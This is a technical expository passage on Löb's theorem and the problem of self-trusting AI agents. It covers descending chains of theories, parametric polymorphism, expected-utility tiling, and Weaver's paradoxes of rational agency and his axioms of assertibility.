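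Replacing "Tₙ proves" with "it is true that" in this argument turns P(n) into "every later P(m) is false", which gives Yablo's paradox. In this paradox, infinitely many people stand in a queue, and each says that everyone further back is saying something false. If the first person is right, everyone else is wrong. But then everyone behind the second person is wrong, which is what the second person said, so the second person is right. This is a contradiction, so the first person must be wrong. The same reasoning applies to everybody in the queue, so they are all wrong, and that makes the first person right. Visser, in *Enayat Theories* (2019), recalls finding a variant independently, in work on a descending hierarchy of truth predicates that circulated as a preprint in 1985. Replacing "true" with "provable" removes the contradiction and leaves a theorem about unsound theories, just as it turns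 Curry's paradox into Löb's theorem.

The theorem does not rule out a more modest kind of trust. Step 3 uses only one instance of the soundness schema for each n, and all of these instances concern sentences of the same logical form.

### Sorting statements by their form

Here, a property of numbers is checkable if a calculation of bounded size settles whether a given number has it. Logicians classify more complicated sentences by the "for every" and "for some" in front of a checkable property, and three of these classes matter in this section.

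| Class | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Π₁ | for every t, something checkable | At no time does the machine destroy the world |
| Σ₁ | for some t, something checkable | At some time somebody presses the button |
| Σ₂ | for some m and every k, something checkable | Some agent will never find a certain proof, however long it looks |

A theory is Π₁-sound if every Π₁ sentence it proves is true, and soundness for the other classes is defined the same way. For the theories considered here, Π₁-soundness is equivalent to consistency. The requirements get stronger down the table, with Σ₁-soundness stronger than consistency and Σ₂-soundness stronger still.

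The sentence in the procrastination proof belongs to the last class. P(m) is the statement that no number k codes a certain proof, so "P(m) holds for some m" is a Σ₂ sentence. The agents in that proof can search forever, and no finite calculation can confirm that an endless search will fail.

### Never destroy the world

Fallenstein's chain asks for less than Herreshoff's, and in return all its theories are sound. Tₙ is now PA with a single extra axiom:

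ψ(n) → "Tₙ₊₁ is consistent"

where ψ(n) says that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. As before, PA can check ψ(n) for each particular n, so each theory proves the next one consistent. The five-step argument for Herreshoff's chain, with ZFC for ZF, shows that all the theories are consistent. Their soundness follows at once, because the only axiom of Tₙ that goes beyond PA says that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent on a certain condition, and Tₙ₊₁ is indeed consistent.

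Consistency is enough for trust about Π₁ sentences. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves that some checkable property holds at every time t, but the property fails at some time. PA can prove that failure by direct calculation, and Tₙ₊₁ contains PA, so Tₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in Tₙ, which proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₙ also proves that the Π₁ theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true.

An agent can therefore complete the argument for approving its successor whenever "if the successor takes action b, then G" is a Π₁ sentence. Fallenstein's example is the goal "do not destroy the world". It has the right form if the world is computable and only a bounded amount of computation can happen before any given time, because one can then check whether the world still exists at time t.

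The goal "press the button some day" does not have this form. A consistent theory, such as PA + "PA is inconsistent", can prove that a number with some checkable property exists when no such number does. So when a successor proves that the button will be pressed later, an agent in Fallenstein's chain cannot infer from that proof that anyone will press it.

Each agent can prove fewer theorems than the one before, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove its own consistency. The chain still never ends, whereas in Fallenstein's story about the mathematician and her advisors, ever weaker systems were supposed to bring it to an end. The loss is small by one common measure, the proof-theoretic ordinal, an infinite number that logicians use to measure a theory's strength. This ordinal cannot rise along the chain, and it cannot fall infinitely often, so from some point on it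 stays the same. Fallenstein conjectures that it equals the ordinal of PA throughout, but did not have time to check.

Anyone uneasy about relying on set theory can let ψ(n) refer to contradictions in T₀ itself. They then only need to believe in the consistency of PA, of PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and of each further theory built the same way.

Before Fallenstein's work, Haim Gaifman had asked whether a computable sequence of consistent theories could descend in this way, and Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay had answered that it could, even with sound extensions of PA. Fallenstein gave designers an explicit and very short definition of such a chain and observed which goals it serves.

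### Press some day

An agent can also trust its successor's proofs of Σ₁ sentences. Pakhomov and Walsh construct a computable sequence of Σ₁-sound theories in which each proves that the next is Σ₁-sound. This seems at first to bring the paradox back, since "somebody will press" is a Σ₁ sentence and each agent may believe its successor's proof of it.

Suppose each agent searches for proofs only for a limited time. Agent n waits if, within its limit, it finds a proof in Tₙ that a later agent presses, and otherwise it presses. Whether a given agent presses is now checkable, so "a later agent presses" is Σ₁. Tₙ proves it by the usual argument that the next agent either presses or has found a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later one does. Since Tₙ is Σ₁-sound, a later agent does press.

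The length of the proofs explains this. If every agent found its proof in time, all of them would wait and the theories would have proved a false Σ₁ sentence, which they never do. So some agent's proof must be too long for it to find in time, and that agent presses the button. The argument sets no limit on how long this takes, so it is of little use to a designer who needs the button pressed soon. But the agents' trust is justified, unlike in Herreshoff's chain.

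The theories that Pakhomov and Walsh use would be an odd choice for an agent. They extend elementary arithmetic, which is much weaker than PA, and each has an axiom implying that a certain fragment of PA proves a false Σ₁ sentence. This claim is false and PA refutes it, although it leads to no false Σ₁ theorems. Changing Fallenstein's definition seems to avoid the problem. Let Tₙ be PA with the axiom "if n does not code a proof in ZFC of a false Σ₁ sentence, then Tₙ₊₁ is Σ₁-sound". If ZFC is Σ₁-sound, the earlier consistency argument still works with Σ₁-soundness in place of consistency, and all the theories are sound.

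### Where trust has to stop

No such chain exists one level higher. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that no program can list a sequence of theories in which the first is Σ₂-sound and each proves that the next is Σ₂-sound. Their result covers theories that extend elementary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, though with the ordinary definition of provability the base theory has to be slightly stronger. The procrastination proof operates at the level of Σ₂-soundness.

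Their proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in place of the formula P. Let D be the sentence "such a sequence exists".

1. Reason in elementary arithmetic together with D, and take a sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, ... of the kind that D describes.
2. It is true that each theory from T₁ onwards proves the next one Σ₂-sound. This truth has a form simple enough that a Σ₂-sound theory cannot contradict it. So T₀ remains consistent if we add it as an axiom.
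3. T₀ also proves that T₁ is Σ₂-sound. With the added axiom, it therefore proves D, because the sequence that starts at T₁ is of the right kind.
4. So elementary arithmetic together with D is consistent.

The system has proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and D is false.

The theorem covers only sequences that a program can list. Antonio Montalbán and Volodya Shavrukov separately asked about sequences that a computer could produce with a halting oracle, a source of correct answers about whether any given program eventually stops. Walsh's *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) still listed a version of this question as open. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how the sequence is specified. If a single relation, decidable with a halting oracle, lists the axioms of all the theories, then a descending sequence of Σ₂-sound theories exists. If each theory is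 specified by the number of a program that lists its axioms, and each theory can prove that the sequence has a next entry, then no such sequence can be computed with the oracle.

This gives agents few new options, because an agent that builds a successor has to write that successor's program, and so must be able to compute which theory the successor will use.

For stronger claims, allowing sequences that no computer could produce doesn't help. Pakhomov and Walsh consider Π¹₁ sentences, which can begin with "for every set of numbers". They prove that there is no infinite sequence of Π¹₁-sound theories in which each theory proves the next one Π¹₁-sound, if every theory extends ACA₀, a standard theory of numbers and sets of numbers, and has axioms that a program can list.

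### Changing the goal to fit the trust

A designer who wants to use Fallenstein's chain for more than safety can try to rewrite other goals as Π₁ sentences. Discounting does this for many of them. In the design of Fallenstein and Soares, the agent needs to establish that one action has at least as much expected utility as another. Suppose that the world is computable, that each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and that each step counts half as much as the one before. After t steps, everything still to come is worth at most 2/2ᵗ. A finite calculation therefore gives the value of an action to within 2/2ᵗ, and "waiting is at least as good as pressing" becomes:

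For every t, the value of waiting over the first t steps is at least the value of pressing over those steps, minus 2/2ᵗ.

Each instance can be checked, so the whole statement is Π₁. This translation fails without discounting, because if nobody has pressed the button after a million steps, the history may still be worth 0 or 1, and calculating another million steps may not narrow this down.

The drawback of discounting is that the agent hardly cares about the distant future. For a long enough time t, it regards a civilization that flourishes for t steps and then dies out as almost as good as one that flourishes forever. Discounting cannot express the goal of someone who finds that unacceptable.

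Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on tiling agents contains a different idea, parametric polymorphism, in which the agent proves that it is safe for κ steps without specifying what number κ is. In one simple version all the agents use the same theory, K. It consists of PA with a new symbol κ for some number and, for every formula A, the axiom

If κ > 0 and K proves A(κ), then A(κ − 1).

K trusts its own theorems here, but when somebody else has used K to prove a statement about κ, K can conclude only that the statement holds for κ − 1. This restriction is enough to keep K consistent. In fact, K's axioms are true whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. Suppose the axioms are true when κ is 6, and let κ be 7. If K proves A(κ), then A(6) is true, because everything K proves holds when κ is 6, and A(6) is what the axiom asserts when κ is 7. The same argument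 works from any number to the next.

The agent takes an action only if K proves that the action keeps the world safe for the next κ steps. To approve a successor with the same rule, the agent has nothing to prove if κ is 0. Otherwise, it must check directly that building the successor is safe for one step. The successor will act only on proofs of safety for κ steps, which by the axiom guarantee safety for another κ − 1 steps, making κ in total. Agents can keep building successors this way indefinitely without losing any mathematical strength. Instead, κ decreases along the chain, which fits Fallenstein's suggestion that something other than strength should decrease. A designer who looks at K from outside knows that its theorems hold for every value of κ, and can conclude that the world is safe for any number of steps.

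This works for safety but not for the button because of the case where κ is 0. A safety goal is trivially met in that case, since nothing can go wrong in zero steps. The goal of pressing the button some day is not, and the agent gets no help from its successor's proofs, so it presses now, like the agent that reasons in ZFC. Weaver's delegation scheme has its own sequence of constants, κᵢ.

### Agents that maximize expected utility

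All these restrictions assume agents that must prove an action achieves its goal. Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility instead. In that paper, an agent trusts its later self if it does not want to modify it.

Their agents follow Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to act as it would have wanted to commit to acting before it learned what situation it was in. In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy, an action for every possible observation, all at once. The tiling theorem for this version follows almost immediately. Any policy that includes self-modification produces the same outward behaviour as some policy without it, so if utility depends only on outward behaviour, the agent has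 no reason to prefer the self-modifying policy. But an agent that has already chosen every later action isn't trusting anyone, and Demski and colleagues accept that the result does not meet the Vingean principle.

The other version chooses one action at a time, so it has to rely on choices it has not yet made. This can cause problems unrelated to logic. Suppose an agent chooses a red or a green button, then loses its memory of the choice and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It receives $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red. An agent that foresaw this would want to modify itself, so a tiling theorem has to assume that such problems do not arise.

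With several assumptions of this kind, Demski and colleagues show that the agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. The agent knows that its later choice will be whichever has the highest expected utility, but need not know which choice that is, so the theorem is closer to what the Vingean principle demands. Two of the assumptions carry much of the weight:

- A self-modification can change only one other choice, and cannot force further self-modifications. This excludes an endless line of successors that each build the next.
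- The agent's estimate of what its later choice will achieve must be at least as high as the value of the best available choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

The second assumption lets the agent rely on a decision without examining it, as the soundness schema did for the proof-based agents. The proof also requires the agent to have probabilities about its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues suggest handling these within the logic of Christiano and colleagues, the same logic that gives probability 1 to a press that never happens. They also conjecture that logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, could yield a more realistic theorem.

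The theorem also does not establish whether the agent's trust is deserved, because the probabilities in it are the agent's own beliefs and no assumption requires them to be accurate. An agent that is wrongly certain that the button will be pressed later already expects the full utility of 1, so it has no reason to modify itself and can wait forever.

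## Four cases where knowing that a proof exists is not enough to act

The chains of theories change what an agent can prove about its successors. A designer can also change the agent's licenses, the sentences whose proof permits an action. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* opens with four cases, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which an agent seems to know enough to act but has no license to act. Weaver told MIRI that these are paradoxes only in that they are highly counterintuitive, since none involves a contradiction. They are useful tests for any rule about licenses.

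In each case, the agent reasons in a system S that contains PA and whose axioms a program can list. The agent may take some action if it has a proof of a sentence A. For the engineer with the spaceship, A is "the ship will not blow up" and the action is building the ship.

| Case | What the agent has established |
|---|---|
| Naturalistic trust | A reliable assistant has found a proof of A in S |
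| Reflective trust | S proves A, but the proof is too long to write out |
| Reflectively coherent trust | For every number n, S proves A(n) |
| Disjunctive trust | Either A is true or S proves A |

### Proofs that the agent has not seen

In the case of naturalistic trust, the engineer faces the original difficulty with a reliable assistant in place of the program. When the assistant reports that it has found a proof of A, the engineer must still fetch the proof and check it line by line.

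That is tedious but possible. In the case of reflective trust, it is not possible, because the proof is too long for anyone to write out. For a concrete example, let K be a sentence that says of itself:

K has no proof in S with fewer than a googolplex symbols.

A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. A short argument in S shows that K is provable in S. If K has a proof with fewer than a googolplex symbols, it is provable. If it has no such proof, a search through all the strings below that length would confirm this, and a record of the search would be a proof of K.

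But if S is consistent, every proof of K has at least a googolplex symbols. A shorter proof would make K false, and S could then refute K by checking that proof. Suppose the engineer has proved that the ship is safe if K is true, and knows no other way to prove it safe. The engineer can show in about a page that S proves the ship safe, but could never write out the proof.

Long proofs also occur in ordinary mathematics. The Paris-Harrington principle, a statement about colourings of finite sets, is true, but PA cannot prove it in general. According to *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle* (2016), even very weak theories prove each instance, but the proofs of some instances become "ridiculously long" in a system with slightly less induction than the natural argument uses.

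### Letting "provable" license the action

The obvious repair is to add a rule that whenever A licenses an action, "S proves A" licenses it too. The engineer may then build the ship but still cannot infer that it is safe, so the rule does not conflict with Löb's theorem. This handles both the assistant's message and the sentence K.

In 1971 Rohit Parikh considered adding a bolder version of this rule to a system: "from a proof of 'S proves A', infer A". *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) explains that this adds no new theorems to PA but makes the proofs of some old ones much shorter. K is an example, since the short proof that K is provable becomes a short proof of K. The rule adds no theorems to any Σ₁-sound theory, as *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018) explains. If such a theory proves "S proves A", then that statement is true, so a proof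 of A already exists.

Parikh's rule is compatible with Löb's theorem because the rule applies only to statements already proved. The soundness schema is much stronger, since it lets an agent infer A from "S proves A" even when "S proves A" is only a supposition within an argument. An agent needs this stronger step to approve a successor that has not yet proved anything.

The licensing rule also passes the button test if ZFC is Σ₁-sound. Suppose the suggester offered a proof in ZFC that "ZFC proves that waiting is as good as pressing". The agent would then wait forever, and ZFC would prove, as before, that waiting is worth nothing. By Σ₁-soundness, ZFC would also prove that waiting is as good as pressing, which would make it inconsistent. The suggester therefore cannot offer such a proof, and the agent presses.

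However, the rule is only as safe as S. The same rule leads an agent reasoning in PA + "PA is inconsistent" to build any ship.

### When every instance is provable

The new rule does not help with reflectively coherent trust, where the license to act is the general statement "for every n, A(n)". The agent can prove each instance of this statement but not the statement itself.

It is often unremarkable that an agent can prove each instance of a statement but cannot prove that all instances hold. Weaver gives the example "the first n digits of π do not contain 100 consecutive 9s". A calculation might confirm this for each n without there being a single reason why it holds for all n. The case becomes paradoxical when the agent has also proved that every instance is provable.

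Goodstein sequences are an example. To form one, take a starting number and write it in powers of 2, with the exponents in powers of 2 as well. Change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result in powers of 3 in the same way, change every 3 to a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. From 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4, it begins:

- 4 = 2²
- 3³ − 1 = 26 = 2·3² + 2·3 + 2
- 2·4² + 2·4 + 2 − 1 = 41

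It continues 60, 83, 109 and keeps growing for an astronomically long time. But it does reach zero, after about 7 × 10¹²¹²¹⁰⁶⁹⁴ steps.

Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches zero. The proof replaces the base in each term with ω, the first infinite number, so that 4 becomes ω^ω and 26 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2. Changing the base does not change these infinite numbers, and subtracting 1 makes them smaller. They cannot shrink forever, so the sequence must end.

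For any particular starting number, all the infinite numbers in this argument lie below some tower of ω's, such as ω^(ω^ω). PA can prove that descending sequences below a tower of any given height come to an end, though it needs a longer proof for a higher tower. PA can also verify the recipe for writing these proofs. So PA proves this statement:

For every n, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence from n reaches zero.

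(Running each sequence to its end would also give a proof for each n. But PA could not use this fact to prove the statement above, because it would first have to prove that every run ends.)

To prove that *every* Goodstein sequence reaches zero, PA would have to deal with all the towers at once. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this, and Rathjen's *Goodstein revisited* (2014) gives an elementary proof of their result. An agent that reasons in PA and needs the general statement to license its action therefore cannot act. The licensing rule would help only if PA proved "PA proves the general statement", but PA does not prove this because the quoted statement is false and PA is Σ₁-sound. The engineer's difficulty with K was the length of the proof, but here no proof exists in PA.

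### Why no system passes this test by itself

An agent that reasons in ZFC can prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches zero, but strengthening a system does not let it take this step in every case. Call a system S reflectively coherent if, whenever it proves "for every n, S proves A(n)", it also proves "for every n, A(n)". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a system could have this property. Weaver uses an argument from a 1962 paper by Solomon Feferman to show that no consistent system of the kind considered here has it.

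Let A(g) be the sentence "g is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in S".

1. Reason in S, and take any number g.
2. If g does not code a proof of 0 = 1, then a finite calculation confirms this, so S proves A(g).
3. If g does code such a proof, then S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g).
4. So S proves "for every g, S proves A(g)".
5. If S is reflectively coherent, it also proves "for every g, A(g)", which says that S is consistent.
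6. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S is then inconsistent.

If S is consistent, the situation in step 3 never arises, but S cannot rule it out.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff nevertheless say that their infinite chain of theories meets the demand for this kind of coherence. Weaver first made this demand in *Predicativity beyond Γ0*, where he criticized a standard view about predicativists, mathematicians who hold that sets must be "built up from below". On that view, a predicativist can establish each member of a series of infinite numbers but not their limit, Γ₀. Weaver objected that if we can show that a rational actor would accept every statement in some set, the actor should see this too and be able to go further. The actor might see that each statement has an acceptable proof and still be unable to accept them all at once, but Weaver found it hard to imagine a plausible set of beliefs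 that would have this effect.

The chain and the impossibility proof are compatible because they concern different versions of the demand. The impossibility proof is about a single system S, which proves that all the instances are provable in S itself. In Herreshoff's chain, Tₙ relies on proofs in the next theory:

If Tₙ proves "for every x, Tₙ₊₁ proves A(x)", then Tₙ proves "for every x, A(x)".

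This follows from the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, applied to formulas that contain a variable. The impossibility proof does not carry over. Suppose A(g) says that g does not code a contradiction in Tₙ. If g did code one, Tₙ would be inconsistent, but Tₙ₊₁ might not be, so we have no reason to expect Tₙ₊₁ to prove A(g). If A(g) instead says that g does not code a contradiction in Tₙ₊₁, the argument works, but it shows only that Tₙ proves the consistency of Tₙ₊₁, which the chain was designed to ensure.

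Feferman had studied a principle of the same two-system kind, the formalized ω-rule. Someone who trusts a system adopts a stronger one, in which they can conclude "for every n, A(n)" once the stronger system proves that the original system proves every instance. The stronger system cannot apply this rule to its own proofs, so the person has to adopt a third system to cover those, and so on.

The version that the chain satisfies is enough for Goodstein sequences. Every proof in PA is also a proof in Tₙ₊₁, so Tₙ can prove that Tₙ₊₁ proves every instance, and then infer that all the sequences reach zero. Since "the sequence from n reaches zero" is a Σ₁ sentence, a chain of Σ₁-sound theories built on PA can do the same without the false theorems of Herreshoff's chain. But if the proofs of the instances use axioms that only Tₙ has, this argument does not help the agent. Weaver's rational actor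 was supposed to trust its own present reasoning, and no agent in the chain can do that.

### Either safe or provably safe

In the case of disjunctive trust, the agent has proved "A, or S proves A" but doesn't know which holds. Weaver credits this formulation to Cameron Freer. The licensing rule requires a proof of A or a proof of "S proves A", and the agent may have neither. It may therefore be unable to act, even though it seems that it should be able to, since A either is true or has a proof.

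In an interview with MIRI, Weaver imagined an engineer who can prove that a spaceship is safe if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and that a proof of its safety exists if the hypothesis is false. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function related to prime numbers, was open at the time. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved it in November 2026, so the engineer could now prove that the ship is safe.

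The sentence "S is consistent" is a more durable choice, because a consistent S can never prove it. Suppose the ship has an autopilot that chooses a course at launch, and accepts a course only after proving in S that the ship will never blow up on it. The engineer doesn't know which course the autopilot will choose, but can reason in S as follows:

- If S is consistent, its Π₁ theorems are true. "The ship will never blow up" is a Π₁ sentence if a computer can simulate the ship, so the ship will never blow up.
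- If S is inconsistent, it proves everything, including that the ship will never blow up.

The engineer has now proved that either the ship is safe or S proves that it is. This does not yet permit the engineer to build it, even under the more liberal rule.

Extending the rule to "S proves that S proves A", and so on, does not help. In the simplest case, let A be "S is consistent". S proves "A, or S proves A", since an inconsistent S proves everything. But if S is Σ₁-sound, it cannot prove any of A, "S proves A", "S proves that S proves A", and so on, because each would imply that S proves its own consistency.

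The difficulty depends on the form of A. Let A be the Σ₁ sentence "the ship will reach its destination some day", again for a ship that a computer can simulate. If A is true, then a finite calculation proves it, and S can verify that S proves A if A is true. So "A, or S proves A" reduces to "S proves A", and the licensing rule applies. No such calculation exists for the ship's safety, because safety is a claim about all future times.

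Any rule that handles this case must let the agent act on the consistency of S without proving it. Reflectively coherent trust must also allow this, because S proves that it can verify, for each number, that the number does not code a contradiction.

### Removing the provability predicates

In all these cases, deleting the words "S proves" turns the sentence that the agent has proved into the agent's license. "For every n, S proves A(n)" becomes "for every n, A(n)", and "A, or S proves A" becomes "A, or A". One could therefore let a sentence license an action whenever deleting "S proves" from it leaves a sentence that licenses the action.

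Weaver rejects this rule because it can turn a true sentence into a false one. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA proves:

If PA proves "PA is consistent", then PA proves 0 = 1.

Deleting "PA proves" in both places leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which means that PA is inconsistent. An agent that followed the rule could take any action that would be justified if PA were inconsistent.

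The problem is in the "if" part of the sentence. Everything PA proves is true, but there are true statements it does not prove. One of them is "PA is consistent", so deleting "PA proves that" from "PA proves that PA is consistent" turns a false condition into a true one.

A more careful rule would delete "S proves" only where the sentence asserts that something is provable, not where it appears as a condition. Weaver doesn't discuss this version. If S is sound, the rule never leads from a true sentence to a false one, and it handles all four cases. But only someone who already believes that S is sound can see that the rule is safe. S cannot prove that it is safe, because the rule allows the step from "S proves 0 = 1" to 0 = 1, and proving that step safe would prove S consistent. An agent that reasons in S therefore cannot use the rule to justify one step of a longer argument, or show that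 a successor that follows the rule will act correctly.

### Adding a truth predicate

The informal argument in the disjunctive case is that A is either true, or provable and therefore true. This argument uses the notion of truth, so to let the agent use it, we can enlarge S to a system S⁺ with a truth predicate for the sentences of S and axioms strong enough to prove that every theorem of S is true. In S⁺, the agent can infer A from "A, or S proves A".

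But the agent now reasons in S⁺, and an equally capable assistant will too. The original problem returns when the assistant reports a proof of A in S⁺, or when the agent proves "A, or S⁺ proves A". The proof of A may use the truth predicate, which does not apply to sentences that contain it.

Letting a truth predicate apply to sentences that contain it would bring back the liar paradox, in which the sentence "this sentence is not true" is true exactly when it is not. The philosopher Saul Kripke defined a partial truth predicate, which leaves such sentences neither true nor false. But Weaver points out that this cannot help either, because Löb's theorem also applies to the enlarged system. No consistent extension of S can prove in general that what it proves is true.

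Löb's theorem is about proof, so one response is to let agents rely on something less conclusive. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a hypothetical algorithm that estimates quantities from heuristic arguments and revises its estimates when it receives new ones. Suppose it receives an argument that there *exists* an argument that a certain quantity is large. If the algorithm trusts itself, it should raise its estimate without waiting to see the second argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out, since a later argument can always overturn the estimate. But nobody can examine the idea properly without a clearer account of how such an algorithm would work.

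Weaver keeps formal proof but weakens what the agent must establish before acting. The agent needs a statement that is weaker than A but still good enough to act on, and that it can derive from "S proves A" even in the middle of an argument. Weaver proposes the statement "A is assertible".

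## Building a system that asserts its own soundness

The word "assertible" comes from philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), the American philosopher John Dewey wrote in 1938 of "warranted assertibility" as the goal of inquiry, and used the phrase in place of both "truth" and "knowledge". Dewey meant claims that have stood up to testing. Weaver sets a higher standard, under which a sentence is assertible only if it has a warrant, an argument that justifies it perfectly. In mathematics a warrant is a proof, meaning an argument that compels a rational person to accept its conclusion. A list of formulas that follows the rules of some system need not be a proof in this sense.

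Weaver (2010), in *Intuitionism and the liar paradox*, argues that assertibility cannot be identified with provability in a strong system such as ZFC, whether or not we know that the axioms of ZFC are valid. If we do know it, we can infer that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC cannot prove, so some valid reasoning lies outside ZFC. If we don't, we cannot be sure that proofs in ZFC are valid. The same dilemma arises for any other proposed system.

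Weaver defends a notion of proof that no formal system captures against the possible objection that it is too vague to use. Without it, he argues, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes would be correct only relative to some set of rules, and mathematics would be a game with symbols. He is more worried that if informal proof is a meaningful notion, then so is the sentence "this sentence is not provable", which seems to lead to a contradiction. He concedes that this makes the traditional notion of informal proof incoherent. His repair combines a weaker logic with a careful choice of axioms.

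### Reasoning without excluded middle

The law of excluded middle is the principle "A or not A". Classical logic accepts it for every sentence, but intuitionistic logic, which grew out of the work of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, does not. An intuitionist asserts "A or B" only with a proof of A, a proof of B, or a method that will produce one of them. An intuitionist who has no proof or refutation of a conjecture, and no method for finding one, therefore cannot assert that it is either true or false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic*, Brouwer regarded the general law as an assumption that every mathematical problem has a solution.

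In this logic, ¬A ("not A") is short for "if A, then 0 = 1". One can still prove ¬A by supposing A and deriving a contradiction. But supposing ¬A and deriving a contradiction proves only ¬¬A, which does not imply A in general.

In *Truth and the liar paradox*, Weaver (2011) gives an example of why excluded middle is doubtful for statements about proof. Let A be the sentence "p is not a proof of this sentence", and let p be the one-line argument "By inspection, p is not a proof of A". If p proved A, it would prove a falsehood, so presumably p does not prove A. But if inspection can always settle such a question, then p is a correct argument for A, and therefore a proof of it.

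Weaver concludes that a rational person can recognize any proof as a proof, but cannot always recognize that something is not a proof. Similarly, we can find out that a computer program stops by running it, but no general method identifies the programs that never stop. Since alleged proofs can refer to one another in circles, we cannot assume in advance that every statement of the form "A is assertible" is either true or false.

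### Five axioms and capture

Weaver writes □A for "A is assertible". Like Prov, the symbol □ applies to the code numbers of sentences, and these sentences may themselves contain □. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* gives five axioms for it:

| | Axiom | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □(A ∨ B) ↔ □A ∨ □B | "A or B" is assertible exactly when A is or B is |
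| 2 | □(A ∧ B) ↔ □A ∧ □B | "A and B" is assertible exactly when both are |
| 3 | (∃n)□A(n) → □(∃n)A(n) | If A(n) is assertible for some n, then so is "for some n, A(n)" |
| 4 | □(∀n)A(n) ↔ (∀n)□A(n) | "For every n, A(n)" is assertible exactly when each A(n) is |
| 5 | □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | If "if A, then B" and A are both assertible, then so is B |

Weaver (2011), in *The semantic conception of proof*, derives these axioms from what it takes to prove each kind of sentence. A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one or the other, which gives the first axiom. The second comes from putting a proof of A and a proof of B together, and the fifth from adding a proof of A to an argument that leads from A to B. Weaver (2009), *Constructive truth and circularity*, includes only the right-to-left half of the first axiom, and the soundness theorem below needs neither half.

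The third axiom is only a one-way implication. A proof of "for some n, A(n)" should describe a method for finding such an n and show that the method works. But concluding that A(n) is assertible for the n that the method finds requires assuming that the proof is sound.

The fourth axiom is the most ambitious. The left-to-right direction is easy, because a proof that A(n) holds for every n also proves A(n) for each particular n. The right-to-left direction turns separate proofs of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on into a single proof that A(n) holds for every n. Weaver justifies this by allowing infinitely long proofs, so that one proof can contain all the separate ones.

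A finite method for generating the separate proofs is no substitute for a proof of the general statement. Consider a program that takes positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, computes aⁿ + bⁿ and cⁿ, and prints a calculation showing that they differ. Fermat's Last Theorem states that they always differ, so the program prints a correct proof in every case. Yet nobody would accept this trivial program as a proof of the theorem. Even a proof that the program always succeeds would establish only that every case is *provable*, which is a different statement from the theorem itself.

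Formal provability has no counterpart to the fourth axiom. For each starting number, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence reaches zero, but it does not prove the general statement that every Goodstein sequence does. Weaver gave MIRI this difference as an example of how assertibility is "nicer" than formal provability.

The remaining principle is capture:

A → □A

Weaver reads capture constructively, so that it requires only a way of turning any proof of A into a proof that A is provable. Read classically, it would mean that every truth has a proof, which seems far too strong. The constructive requirement is easy to meet if a proof must be recognizable as one. Somebody who does not realize that they have proved A has not been compelled to accept it, so whatever proves A also proves that A has a proof. *Truth and meaningfulness* (Weaver 2025) adds a more metaphysical defence. On one constructivist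 view, mathematicians create the mathematical universe by adopting ever stronger axioms, and no statement is true until there are axioms that prove it.

A reader who rejects both defences can still accept capture for sentences of arithmetic. If proofs may be infinitely long, every arithmetical truth has one, because a proof of "for every n, A(n)" can prove A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on in turn. Capture for arithmetic also makes □ very different from provability in a fixed system. Weaver's system keeps excluded middle for sentences of arithmetic, and from "A or not A" capture yields "□A or □¬A". So the system proves, for each arithmetical sentence, that either it or its negation is assertible. But by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no consistent extension of PA whose axioms a program can list proves or refutes every arithmetical sentence.

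Capture also fails for provability in PA, since "PA is consistent" is true but PA does not prove it. But with intuitionistic logic, even formal provability can obey capture. Heyting arithmetic has the same axioms about numbers as PA but uses intuitionistic logic. *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (2024) describes an extension of it, HA*, in which every sentence A implies that HA* proves A.

### Why release is missing

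The converse of capture is release:

□A → A

Release (□A → A) looks even more obvious than capture, since a perfect justification for A ought to guarantee A. Weaver leaves it out because every attempt to justify it is circular. To prove it constructively, we would need a way to turn any proof of □A into a proof of A. A proof of □A identifies some argument p and shows that p proves A, so the natural method is to use p as the proof of A. This works only if p really does prove A. We would therefore have to assume that proofs are reliable, including proofs that use release itself.

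Weaver compares two ways of strengthening PA. Anyone who accepts PA can also accept PA + "PA is consistent", because the new axiom asserts only the consistency of a system they already accept. But the diagonal lemma gives a sentence that asserts the consistency of PA together with that sentence itself. Adding it to PA produces a system that proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. Release resembles this self-referential sentence, since it asserts the soundness of every proof, including any that use Release.

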